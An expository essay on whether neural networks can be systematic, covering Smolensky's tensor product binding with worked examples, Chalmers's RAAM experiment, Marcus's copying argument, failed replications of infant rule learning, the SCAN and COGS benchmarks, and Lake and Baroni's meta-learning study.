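A network represents things as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it needs a way to combine vectors that keeps track of who does what. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed using the tensor product, which consists of every product of a number from one vector with a number from another. He gives each filler a vector and each role a vector, binds a filler to a role by taking their tensor product, and adds up the bindings:

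structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here the f's are the fillers, the r's are their roles and ⊗ is the tensor product.

For example, let a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1) represent two people, and let the roles be agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6). To bind a to the agent role, we multiply the agent vector by each number in a. Multiplying by 1 gives the row (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying by 2 gives the row (1.2, 1.6). The table shows this binding and the others we need for aRb and bRa. Each entry is a matrix, or grid of numbers, written as two rows.

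| | aRb | bRa |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binding | (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) | (1.8, 2.4), (0.6, 0.8) |
| Patient binding | (2.4, −1.8), (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6), (1.6, −1.2) |
| Sum | (3, −1), (2, 1) | (2.6, 1.8), (2.2, −0.4) |

The two sums differ, although they come from the same four vectors. (The relation R would be a third filler in a third role. The example leaves it out because three independent roles need vectors with at least three numbers.)

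To find out who the agent of aRb is, we multiply each row of its matrix by the agent vector, number by number, and add up the products:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is a. The patient vector recovers b, (3, 1), in the same way. The agent vector recovers a because its dot product with itself is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which leaves a unchanged, and its dot product with the patient vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which removes b.

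A network can carry out both procedures. It needs one group of units for the filler, another for the role, and a "binding unit" for each pairing of a filler unit with a role unit, so the example needs four binding units. Each binding unit multiplies the activations of its filler unit and its role unit and adds the product to its existing activation. The network can therefore store several bindings in the same units, one after another.

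This procedure works the same way for every filler and role. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses this to answer the complaint that networks are systematic only if someone happens to wire them that way. He argues that this may be true of networks in general, but that a tensor product network with vectors for a, R, b and the roles can always represent bRa if it can represent aRb. A designer who wanted to leave out bRa would have to add something to keep b out of the agent role, just as a grammar needs an extra restriction to exclude a sentence its rules would otherwise generate. This doesn't meet the demand for a law of systematicity, because a theorist would still have to explain why brains combine vectors in this way.

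### Using the structure without taking it apart

A network can also swap agent and patient without first recovering a or b. If we multiply the matrix for aRb by the matrix with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96), we get the matrix for bRa. The first number, for instance, is 3 × 0.96 + (−1) × 0.28 = 2.6. Because we can calculate the swapping matrix from the two role vectors alone, the process is structure-sensitive. It swaps agent and patient whatever the fillers are, including fillers that the network has never combined before.

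Smolensky proves a similar result for the basic operations of LISP, which build binary trees and take them apart. For example, one fixed matrix turns the vector for any tree into the vector for its right branch. If a tree has a on the left and a smaller tree made of b and c on the right, the matrix produces the vector for the smaller tree.

### When roles overlap

The agent and patient vectors in the example are orthogonal, so their product is 0. If the patient vector were (1, 0) instead, the matrix for aRb would have the rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6), and multiplying it by the agent vector would give (2.8, 2.6), which is a + 0.6b. Smolensky calls this contamination "intrusion". Its size is the product of the two role vectors, here 0.6, so the more similar the roles are, the more their fillers get mixed up.

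We can still recover a exactly if we multiply by a different vector, (0, 1.25), whose product with the agent vector is 1 and with the new patient vector is 0. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, some information may be unrecoverable. In the extreme case where agent and patient have the same vector, the binding problem returns because aRb and bRa have the same matrix.

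Letting roles overlap still has an advantage. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky points out that if similar roles have similar vectors, what a network learns about an item in one role can carry over to a similar role. Distributed coding of items has the same advantage, as with the red and green apples.

Vectors with N numbers allow at most N independent roles. With more roles than that, the system gradually becomes less accurate. Smolensky calculates that if role vectors of length 1 are chosen at random, the expected intrusion of one role into another is proportional to 1/√N. The number of bindings the network can hold before the expected intrusions add up to as much as the correct filler is proportional to √N. His formula gives about 13 bindings for role vectors with 100 numbers and about 126 for vectors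 with 10,000. This estimate is pessimistic, because intrusions with opposite signs partly cancel. A set of separate slots, by contrast, is perfectly accurate until every slot is full, and then it can hold nothing more.

### Two facts at once, and facts inside facts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case of two beliefs held at once, that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally, is also a problem for tensor products. If we represent "a loves b and b loves a" by adding the matrices for aRb and bRa, we get the rows (5.6, 0.8) and (4.2, 0.6). Adding the matrices for aRa and bRb gives the same rows, so we couldn't distinguish two people who love each other from two people who each love only themselves. Smolensky notes the same ambiguity in strings of letters, where adding "ab" to "cd" gives the same result as adding "ad" to "cb".

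The solution is to make the roles themselves structured. The network can bind a to the role of agent in the first fact, which is itself the tensor product of a vector for "agent" and a vector for "first fact":

a ⊗ agent ⊗ first.

The same device represents facts inside other facts. In "Bill knows that John loves Mary", John is the agent of the thing known, so his vector is multiplied by one vector for "agent" and another for "thing known". In principle, facts can be nested this way without limit.

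Each further level of structure multiplies the number of units needed by the number of basic roles. If a filler takes 100 units and there are three basic roles, one level needs 300 units, two levels need 900 and five levels need 24,300. Smolensky's random roles can fit structures of any length into a network of fixed size, but errors grow as the structures get longer.

### Compressing a structure to the size of a word

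The computer scientist Jordan Pollack found a way to keep the size constant. His recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller layer of hidden units. In the version that Chalmers used, three groups of 13 input units feed into 13 hidden units, which feed into three groups of 13 output units. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches the input. The 39 input values reach the output only through the 13 hidden units, so the pattern on those units must preserve enough information to rebuild all three inputs.

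After training, the first half of the network is an encoder that turns three items into one pattern, and the second half is a decoder that turns the pattern back into three items. The pattern is the same size as a single item, so it can go back into the encoder as part of a larger structure. For example, the network can encode "is loved" as a phrase and then combine the result with other patterns to encode "Michael is loved by John". Running the decoder repeatedly recovers the words.

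RAAM patterns are compositional only in the functional sense. Van Gelder reports that careful analysis of the hidden units finds nothing that could count as a token of an original item. A designer using tensor products chooses the rule of combination and can prove that it works, but RAAM learns its rule through training, and the only way to find out whether the network can encode a given structure is to try.

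### Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences

A decoder can recover the structure from a compressed pattern, so the pattern must still contain that information. But Chalmers concedes that if a network always had to decode a pattern before using it, the network would be processing symbols in the usual way and would only store information in the compressed patterns. He therefore tested whether a network could operate on the patterns directly.

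He used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for subject, verb and object gave 125 sentences of each kind. The RAAM network learned to encode all 250 as patterns over 13 units and to decode them correctly.

Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. The decoder turned all 50 output patterns into the correct passive sentences. A network trained to turn passive patterns into active ones also made no mistakes.

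If the second network had only memorised 75 associations, it should have done no better than chance on the rest. It had evidently learned something general about the positions of the words, yet it never produced separate patterns for "John", "loves" and "Michael". The matrix that exchanges a and b shows how this is possible, because it moves fillers between roles without identifying them.

The test was easy, though. The encoder had been trained on all 250 sentences, including the 50 that were new to the second network, so only the transformation was tested on new material. Every name had also appeared in every position. Michael, for instance, is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random selection of 75 would almost certainly include some of these. The network was never tested on a subject that had appeared only as an object in training, which is one of the harder grades of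 generalisation that Hadley later distinguished. Chalmers claims only that a network of this kind can exist. He says that the experiment is not a model of learning, because people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form the passive.

That refutes the claim that structure-sensitive processing is impossible without Classical constituents, but it doesn't show that networks can do without them in general, and Lormand gives a reason to doubt that they can. He compares compressed patterns to abbreviations that tiny clerks in the head write on blackboards to save space. The clerks can store the abbreviations, but they must write them out in full before reasoning with them. Suppose their rule is to look for whatever container holds the thing they want. To apply it both to sugared coffee in a cup and to tools in a hardware store, they have to find out which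 thing and which container each abbreviation refers to. Lormand argues that a network that didn't unpack its compressed patterns would need a separate connection for every case, and so would be reduced to mere association.

This is too strong as a general claim about unpacking, because Chalmers's network applied one transformation to 50 sentences without a separate connection for each. But forming a passive only rearranges items, whereas Lormand's rule also requires the system to check that the thing it wants is the same as the thing in the container. Chalmers's experiment did not test whether a network can compare items across two representations in this way.

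### Can absent parts cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin attack tensor products at a more basic level. The matrix for aRb has no Classical constituents, since the vector (1, 2) appears nowhere in the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). As Aydede quotes them, they conclude that if the effects of such a vector nevertheless depend on its constituents, "that's a miracle". The argument is as follows:

1. Only something that is actually present can cause anything.
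2. When a network produces the matrix for aRb, a and b are not present as parts of it.
3. Therefore, a and b cannot cause what the network does next.
4. A process is sensitive to constituent structure only if the constituents help to cause what it does.
5. Therefore, no process can be sensitive to the constituent structure of the matrix.

They add that a vector has no unique set of parts. The rows (3, −1) and (2, 1) are the sum of a as agent and b as patient, but they are also the sum of a filler (3, 2) in the role (1, 0) and a filler (−1, 1) in the role (0, 1). The four numbers alone don't determine which analysis is correct. Guarini replies that the same is true of sentences. One could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a Classical machine cuts at the spaces only because its designers built it to. A tensor product network is similarly built to use particular role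 vectors, and these determine the analysis.

This answers the objection about uniqueness, but not the one about causes. The latter is easier to assess when the role vectors are (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient. The matrix for aRb then has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Its first column is a and its second is b, so both are physically present in separate slots. Smolensky shows that most earlier networks for structured material used this sort of code. NETtalk, for instance, had a separate group of input units for each of seven letter positions.

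He also points out that if every unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs, the version with slots and the version with mixed roles behave in the same way, given suitably adjusted weights. They differ in how damage to individual units affects them and in what they can easily learn. Both versions can exchange a and b, for example, the first by swapping the two columns and the second by multiplying by the matrix with 0.96 and 0.28. If a and b explain the result in the first case, it is hard to see why they would be irrelevant in the second, where the result is the same and depends on a and b in the same way.

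The argument goes wrong in the step from the second line to the third. Something can affect a sum without being a separate part of it. The number 3 in the matrix for aRb is the sum of 0.6 from a and 2.4 from b, and replacing a with someone else changes the number and everything the network calculates from it. Fodor and McLaughlin can insist that only the activation of 3 is a cause. But the physical causes in a computer are voltages, and we still say that a symbol caused something, because the voltages would have been different if the symbol had been different.

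An anonymous reviewer asked Fodor and McLaughlin whether a network might be sensitive to these "imaginary" parts without making them explicit. According to the passage that Chalmers quotes, they replied that the question missed the point, and they returned to their demand for a law. They did not argue that such sensitivity was impossible, so their case depends more on the demand for a law than on the supposed miracle.

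### Does a tensor product system merely implement symbols?

The equivalence between slots and mixed roles also helps the classical side. If the two versions do the same thing, and the one with slots is an ordinary symbol system, then the one with mixed roles seems to be a symbol system too. LISP's basic operations carry over exactly, which strengthens this suspicion.

Guarini denies that a tensor product network implements a classical system. In his view, one system implements another only if their states and steps correspond one to one. Classical processes manipulate constituents and tensor product processes have none to manipulate, so the steps cannot correspond. Aydede disagrees and counts such a network as having a language of thought. On his analysis, a notation for logic must give different sentences different tokens and provide a mechanical way to recover each complex sentence's parts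 and form. Ordinary notation does this by writing the parts side by side. Gödel numbering also does it, and tensor products would too if unbinding is reliable enough.

Smolensky agrees that the information in a mind can often be usefully described in symbols, and he wants networks to represent the trees that linguists draw. But he does not want them to process these trees by applying symbolic rules one at a time, because he thinks a network that merely implemented such rules would be as brittle as any other symbolic program. Instead, he wants all the units to act at once to satisfy many "soft" constraints, which can outweigh one another. Guarini calls the result a split-level architecture, in which representations belong to the level of whole patterns but, as Smolensky had already argued in 1988, only the level of individual units has exact laws.

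Fodor and McLaughlin object that every science becomes more precise at a lower level, and that this does not make chemistry a false theory of chemicals. Guarini replies by imagining networks with perfect hardware. If such a network implements a Classical program, we can predict everything it will do from the program alone, but if it has a split-level architecture, a description in terms of representations still leaves something out.

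This reply works only for networks that process patterns in the way Smolensky hopes. The matrix that exchanges a and b does not qualify, because "swap the agent and the patient" describes what it does completely and exactly. Its defenders can still say that it has no Classical constituents, but then the dispute with Aydede is about how to use the term "language of thought". The case for a real alternative is stronger when roles overlap or the network is overloaded, because the network will then confuse the fillers of similar roles more often than those of dissimilar ones. We would not expect this from a program that treats roles as arbitrary labels. If people make the same pattern of errors, that would be evidence that their minds work more like Smolensky's network than like the program.

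### What became of the idea

The philosophers did not agree. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* judged it generally unclear whether the models of Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Smolensky later said he had solved the problem in principle, with vectors that encode Classical trees. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, replied that the solution "still doesn't work", and McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, partly answered a paper by Smolensky.

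Other researchers built on the mathematics and tried to avoid the growth in size. Their systems, known as vector symbolic architectures, bind two vectors into a third of the same length. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, among the best known, do this by summing the tensor product along its diagonals. In the example, binding a to the agent role gives four products, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Plate's method adds 0.6 to 1.6 and 0.8 to 1.2, which gives the vector (2.2, 2).

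A sentence of any depth then fits into a vector of fixed length, but unbinding returns only a noisy version of the filler. The system has to compare this version with every item in a stored list and choose the closest. With vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the closest item is usually the right one, unless the structure has too many parts. The stored list reintroduces something like a set of discrete symbols, although the vector for the sentence still doesn't contain any of them.

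For most of this time, researchers built tensor products into networks by hand. McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation from the same family to trained networks, including large language models. Nobody had designed those networks to use such a code, so training alone can apparently lead a network to something close to it, and how language models bind items to roles is now an empirical question.

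## Can a trained network apply a rule to new items?

Tensor products treat every filler the same way by design. A network that learns its weights from examples is systematic only if what it learns extends to cases not in those examples. Whether it passes a test of systematicity depends heavily on how new the test items are.

### How new is a new sentence?

In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) distinguishes three grades of systematicity by comparing the sentences a network can handle with those it was trained on.

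| Grade | In training | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Mary saw Jane", "Jane saw Tom" | "Mary saw Tom" |
| Quasi | "Jane saw Tom", "Bob knows that Tom saw Jane" | "Bob knows that Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | "Tom saw Jane", but never "Tom" as an object | "Jane saw Tom" |

A weakly systematic network can handle new combinations of words, but only if each word appeared in the same position during training. A quasi-systematic network can also do this for sentences inside other sentences. A strongly systematic network can also handle words in positions where they never appeared during training.

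Hadley thinks people are strongly systematic from an early age. He imagines a girl at a zoo whose mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon afterwards the girl says that this otter is chasing the other one. She has used "otter" as a subject, though she has never heard it used that way.

He then examines two networks that seemed to refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. One, by Mark St. John and James McClelland, learned to identify who did what in active and passive sentences. Ten nouns and ten verbs gave 2,000 possible sentences, of which 1,750 were used for training and 250 for testing. The network interpreted 97% of the test sentences correctly. But each noun is the subject of 200 sentences. For a noun never to have been a subject in training, all 200 would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the selection was random. The test therefore showed only weak systematicity.

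The other network, by Jeffrey Elman, learned to predict the next word of a sentence. Its first training phase used 10,000 simple sentences made from ten nouns and twelve verbs. Hadley calculated that these words allow at most 1,320 different simple sentences, so the training almost certainly included every word in every position.

Hadley concludes that neither experiment gives any reason to credit the networks with more than weak systematicity. That conclusion covers only two tests and does not prove that networks cannot do better. Other researchers later described networks that reached strong systematicity.

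### Copying a binary number

Marcus gave a reason to expect networks to fail beyond the weak grade. In the chapter *Relations between Variables* of *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), he describes a network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. The training examples, such as 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, all end in 0, and the correct output for each is the number itself. People who see these examples expect the output for 1111 to be 1111, but the network usually gives 1110.

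The network has an input unit and an output unit for each digit, with hidden units in between. Backpropagation changes each weight according to

change in weight = learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activation of the sending unit.

The correct value of the last output unit is 0 in every example, so training adjusts the weights into this unit until its output stays at 0. All the output units receive activation from the same hidden units, but the weights into each output unit are adjusted using only that unit's error. The last unit therefore does not learn to copy its digit, however well the other three learn to copy theirs. The last input unit also has an activation of 0 in every example. This makes the product in the formula 0, so the weights leading out of that unit never change from their random starting values.

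A network can fail to copy a new number even when its last input unit was active in training. Marcus showed this with a network that had an extra input unit, which indicated whether to copy the number or invert it (turning 1110 into 0001). He trained it to invert all 16 numbers but to copy only those ending in 0. The last input unit was therefore often active, and the last output unit learned to produce both digits, but the network still could not copy 1111.

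He found the same failure with words. He trained Elman's kind of network, with a separate unit for each word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". The network did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even after further training on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket".

The answer 1110 is mathematically consistent with the training examples. The last digit of the output was never 1 in training, so "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the examples equally well. The example shows that people and this type of network generalize from the same evidence in different ways.

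In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), Marcus argues that a popular class of networks cannot extend such relations outside the training space, the region of possible inputs that the examples cover. Here, the training space contains all the numbers ending in 0, even those not among the examples. If a network has a separate unit for each word in each position, a word in a new position is also outside the training space, which would explain why strong systematicity is hard for such a network.

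### What Marcus claims

Marcus thinks people can extend some relations to any item, and that this requires operations over variables. For him, "the question is not whether the mind performs operations over variables but how". He thinks networks can represent rules but do not always do so. In his view, a network that performs operations over variables implements a rule rather than replacing it.

Suppose a network has one input unit, whose activation equals the whole number it represents, connected to one output unit with a weight of 1. The network copies every number, including those absent from its training. The input unit is a variable whose value is its activation. Training can only replace f(x) = x with another function of the same kind, such as f(x) = 2x, so the network could never learn a telephone directory, where the numbers follow no rule.

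A network with one unit per digit can represent copying too, if each input unit connects only to its counterpart in the output. A computer chip copies numbers with essentially the same wiring. But the network can also represent many other relations, and backpropagation doesn't favour copying when the examples leave a digit untested. Marcus suspects that the brain uses registers, which are memory cells whose contents can change quickly, and basic instructions such as "copy" and "compare" that work on any contents.

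He does not claim that people always generalise so freely. In a 1996 experiment, participants pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their movements most at those locations, and less the further away a target was. A network that generalises mainly to items close to its training examples could be a good model of this behaviour.

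Marcus's explanation also depends on each output unit having its own weights. If a designer makes a network use the same weights for all four digits, whatever it learns about copying the first three also applies to the last. Convolutional networks and transformers both reuse weights at different positions. Marcus can reply that such a design builds in an operation over variables, because it guarantees that every digit is treated the same way. That is a reasonable description, but an operation over variables in this sense requires much less than a Classical architecture, because the shared weights could work on activations that contain no symbols as parts.

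### Do infants learn rules?

In 1999, Marcus and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can extend a pattern to new items. Each infant listened to three-syllable strings for two minutes. Some heard ABA strings, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The researchers then played strings of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker beside a flashing light, and measured how long the infants looked towards the light. On average, the infants looked for 9.0 seconds when a string broke the pattern they had heard and for 6.3 seconds when it followed it. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer for strings that broke the pattern.

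The test syllables were all new, so the infants could not have relied on which syllables had followed which. A second experiment ruled out an explanation based on sequences of voiced and unvoiced consonants, such as "d" and "t". A third compared AAB with ABB, so noticing a repeated syllable would not help. Both gave results similar to the first. Elman's network failed the task, whether it had one unit per syllable or one per phonetic feature.

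Network modellers quickly built alternatives. By Marcus's count, at least nine appeared in less than a year. He argues that the successful ones contain an operation over variables, whether or not their designers say so:

- Shultz used one input unit for each position in the string and represented syllables by numbers, such as 1 for "ga" and 3 for "li". A single connection can then copy any syllable.
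- Seidenberg and Elman trained a network with a signal from outside it, which was 1 if two syllables were the same and 0 if they differed. The rule was therefore in the training signal.
- Dominey and Ramus tried their network with and without registers and a comparison operation, and only the version that had them matched the infants.

Altmann and Dienes's network contains no such operation, and it learned new strings faster when they followed the pattern from training. However, Marcus found that it relied on which syllable came last. In a follow-up test, it favoured "fe wo wo" over "fe wo fe" after ABA training, while infants treated "fe wo wo" as the unfamiliar pattern.

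Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, are not convinced by all of Marcus's reinterpretations. Negishi's recurrent network, for example, also represents syllable features by numbers, but its hidden units transform these numbers in a way that prevents direct copying. Other modellers questioned whether the infants needed a rule at all. If infants automatically hear whether each syllable matches the one before, ABB ends in "different, same" and AAB ends in "same, different", and ordinary statistical learning could distinguish the two. But detecting sameness between any two syllables is close to what Marcus means by an operation over variables, so this reply moves the rule from learning to perception.

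More recent experiments have weakened the evidence for the finding. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) repeated the second experiment with the original syllable recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds when the pattern changed and for 6.52 seconds when it did not. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the English sounds may have been too unfamiliar to the Dutch infants.

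That explanation became less plausible when *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It found strong evidence for no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. Neither age nor growing up with several languages made a difference. *Brief Report* tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and found no evidence of rule learning at either age.

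Infants are therefore no longer known to succeed at this task, so a network that fails it may be doing no worse than they do. The argument about copying is unaffected, because it relies only on adults being able to copy 1111 and complete "a blicket is a". But without the infant study, there is much less reason to think that this ability comes before language and might help children learn it.

### SCAN: the held-out "jump"

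By the 2010s, recurrent networks could translate sentences they had not seen in training. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) had such networks translate simple commands into actions to test whether they had learned rules. In their SCAN benchmark, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The benchmark has 20,910 commands, built from thirteen words. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

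| Test | Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" on its own, and all commands with other verbs | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test requires only weak systematicity, and the networks needed few examples for it. When Lake and Baroni trained one of the best networks on 1% of the commands, it got about 5% of the rest right. With 2% this rose to 54%, and with 4% to 93%. Even the smaller training sets, though, contained nearly all the phrases that made up the test commands.

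In the "jump" test, the networks had learned what "jump" means and what "twice" does to "walk", "run" and "look", but they could not carry out "jump twice". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes such failures to real patterns in the training set. "Jump" never occurred there with another word, just as Marcus's numbers never ended in 1.

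The networks scored low on longer commands partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni told the best network how many actions to produce, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Greater length also raises a separate question about memory.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objects that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so a good score might not be evidence of rules either. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues instead tested whether networks could combine familiar words into new commands such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably in some cases, but Loula and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned the rules of composition. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. A network that had mastered "twice" for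 some verbs but not "around" would have made errors with a clear pattern.

Changes to the network or its training helped more. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* reports a large improvement from a network that processes the meanings of words separately from their arrangement. Lake and Baroni later had success by training a network on many small languages.

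### COGS: words and structures

*COGS* (2020), by Kim and Linzen, requires a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. It has 21 types of generalisation. In the lexical types, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training, as when a noun that was always a subject becomes an object. This is close to Hadley's strong grade. In the structural types, the sentences combine structures in new ways. For example, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" occurs only as an object in training and then becomes a subject.

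Kim and Linzen tested a transformer and two recurrent networks, which all scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, but only 16% to 35% on the generalisation types. Structural generalisation was harder than lexical. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests this is because a network can solve the lexical cases by learning to fill fixed templates, whereas a new structure needs a new template.

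Part of the difficulty came from how COGS writes its formulas. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three details of the notation that strongly affect the scores but have nothing to do with what the sentences mean. A low score on COGS can therefore reflect trouble with the notation as well as with meaning.

Larger language models were not reliably better at such tasks. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments from 2022 in which Qiu and colleagues compared models of different sizes on translating sentences into formal representations. When they trained all of a model's weights on the task, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still not as well as smaller models trained on the task. These results may not hold for current models.

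SCAN is also a different test for a language model, because the model's training data already contains "jump" in almost every construction. Leaving the word out of a small set of commands therefore doesn't make its use new. Testing such a model for strong systematicity requires invented words, or some other way of knowing what was in its training data.

### Which examples are enough?

A larger training set may help because it has more examples or because it has more varied combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated these explanations in vision models by varying the number of images, the number of different concepts and the share of possible combinations covered in training. More variety improved generalisation to new combinations, but more images alone did not.

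With enough combinations in training, the models came to represent each image as a sum of parts, one for each concept. Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from few combinations. Colours and shapes show why. If the pattern for a red apple is a vector for red plus a vector for apple, and the same holds for other fruits, then

red pear = red apple + green pear − green apple.

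With two colours and two shapes, three combinations determine the fourth, and with ten of each, 19 suitably chosen combinations determine all 100. Uselis and colleagues tested two widely used pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. Both did better than chance on new combinations but made errors, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

The 19 combinations must include every colour and every shape at least once. If we apply the same scheme to relations, with one vector for John as lover and another for Mary as beloved, the network must be trained on each person in each role. It can then achieve weak systematicity from few examples. If a person has appeared only as a lover in training, the network must also connect the two vectors for that person to handle them as the beloved. Tensor products connect these vectors automatically, but training on varied combinations alone does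 not guarantee that a network will learn to do so.

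## Can practice on many small languages make a network systematic?

The networks that failed SCAN's "jump" test had learned a single language in which every word kept its meaning, so nothing in their training rewarded them for working out a new word from a few examples and then using it like the others. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a network practice at this by training it on a long series of small invented languages, then tested it on a new one. They call the method meta-learning (learning how to learn) for compositionality, and they presented the result as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

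### A language of coloured discs

In the test language, some words stand for coloured discs and others for functions that repeat or rearrange them. People and networks received 14 example instructions with their correct outputs. Lake and Baroni varied which word had which meaning, and the table shows one version.

| What the examples demonstrate | Examples |
|---|---|
| Colour words | dax: yellow; fep: red; blicket: pink; gazzer: green |
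| "Wif" repeats a disc three times | blicket wif: pink pink pink; dax wif: yellow yellow yellow |
| "Zup" surrounds the second disc with the first | blicket zup fep: pink red pink; fep zup dax: red yellow red |
| "Kiki" swaps what is on either side | blicket kiki fep: red pink; dax kiki blicket: pink yellow |
| Combinations | blicket wif kiki fep: red pink pink pink; blicket kiki fep wif: red red red pink; fep kiki dax zup blicket: yellow pink yellow red; fep zup dax kiki blicket: pink red yellow red |

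The important word is "gazzer", which appears in the examples only on its own, never with a function word. To answer "gazzer wif" with three green discs, one has to treat "gazzer" like "dax" and "blicket".

One of the ten test instructions was "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". To interpret it, we first need to know which words belong together. The output for "blicket kiki fep wif" is red red red pink, so "wif" tripled only the red disc and "kiki" then did the swapping. If "kiki" had come first, the output would have been red pink three times over. "Kiki" therefore applies last, and the instruction divides into

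(gazzer zup fep) kiki (dax wif).

The left part gives green red green and the right part gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" puts the right part first, so the answer is

yellow yellow yellow green red green.

This has six discs, while the longest output among the examples has four.

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people online, who could see the examples throughout. The participants gave the correct output 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct output was longer than any in the examples. Their mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter, they gave one disc for each word, as if "wif" were the name of a colour. They also sometimes kept the discs in the order of the words, answering "fep kiki gazzer", for instance, with red green instead of green red.

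### Practice on 100,000 languages

The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It received all the examples from one language and a new instruction as a single string, and had to produce the discs for that instruction. Training then adjusted its weights in the usual way.

A program randomly generated 100,000 languages, each with four colour words and three function words. A function took one or two arguments and produced a sequence of two to eight items from them. For example, it might turn A and B into B A B A A. "Dax" could mean red in one language and be a function word in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights would not help. The network could succeed only by learning how to get meanings from the examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

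The test language was not among the 100,000 practice languages, even in a version with different words and colours. But the network had encountered the word "gazzer" in thousands of other languages, with many meanings and in many positions. The test resembles one for Hadley's strong grade of systematicity if we compare its instructions only with the 14 examples, but it is much weaker if we compare them with everything the network had practised. Lake and Baroni accept this, and conclude that their method works when a new language resembles the practised ones, even if the test instructions differ from the examples that come with them.

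| Who or what answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Network with practice, best training run | 100% |
| Network with practice, average of ten runs | 92.9% |
| Same type of network, trained only on the 14 examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, best way of presenting the task | 58% |
| GPT-4, examples and questions in random order | 14% |

The 0% in the table is the best evidence that practice made the difference, since the architecture was the same. In the GPT-4 tests, Lake and Baroni put all ten questions in one prompt, and GPT-4 scored 58% only when they sorted the examples and questions from short to long. GPT-4 was the strongest model available to them in 2023, so these figures don't show how well current models would do.

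Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of words during training. Errors on SCAN's "jump" test fell from 99% to 0.22%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on the three types of new sentence structure in COGS.

### Training on human mistakes

Lake and Baroni wanted the network to make the same kinds of mistakes as people. In the main version of their training, the target was the correct output for 80% of the instructions and a simulated human mistake for the other 20%. Some of these mistakes used one disc per word, and others swapped a function's two arguments. When Lake and Baroni sampled from the trained network's possible answers instead of taking the most likely one, 82.4% of the samples were correct, close to the human figure.

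Much of this similarity therefore comes from the training targets. Lake and Baroni also compared how well several models predicted people's individual answers. The network trained on outputs that included mistakes did better than one trained only on correct outputs, but no better than a symbolic program that had the correct grammar and made the same kinds of mistake. So human errors on this task are no reason to prefer a network to a symbolic program.

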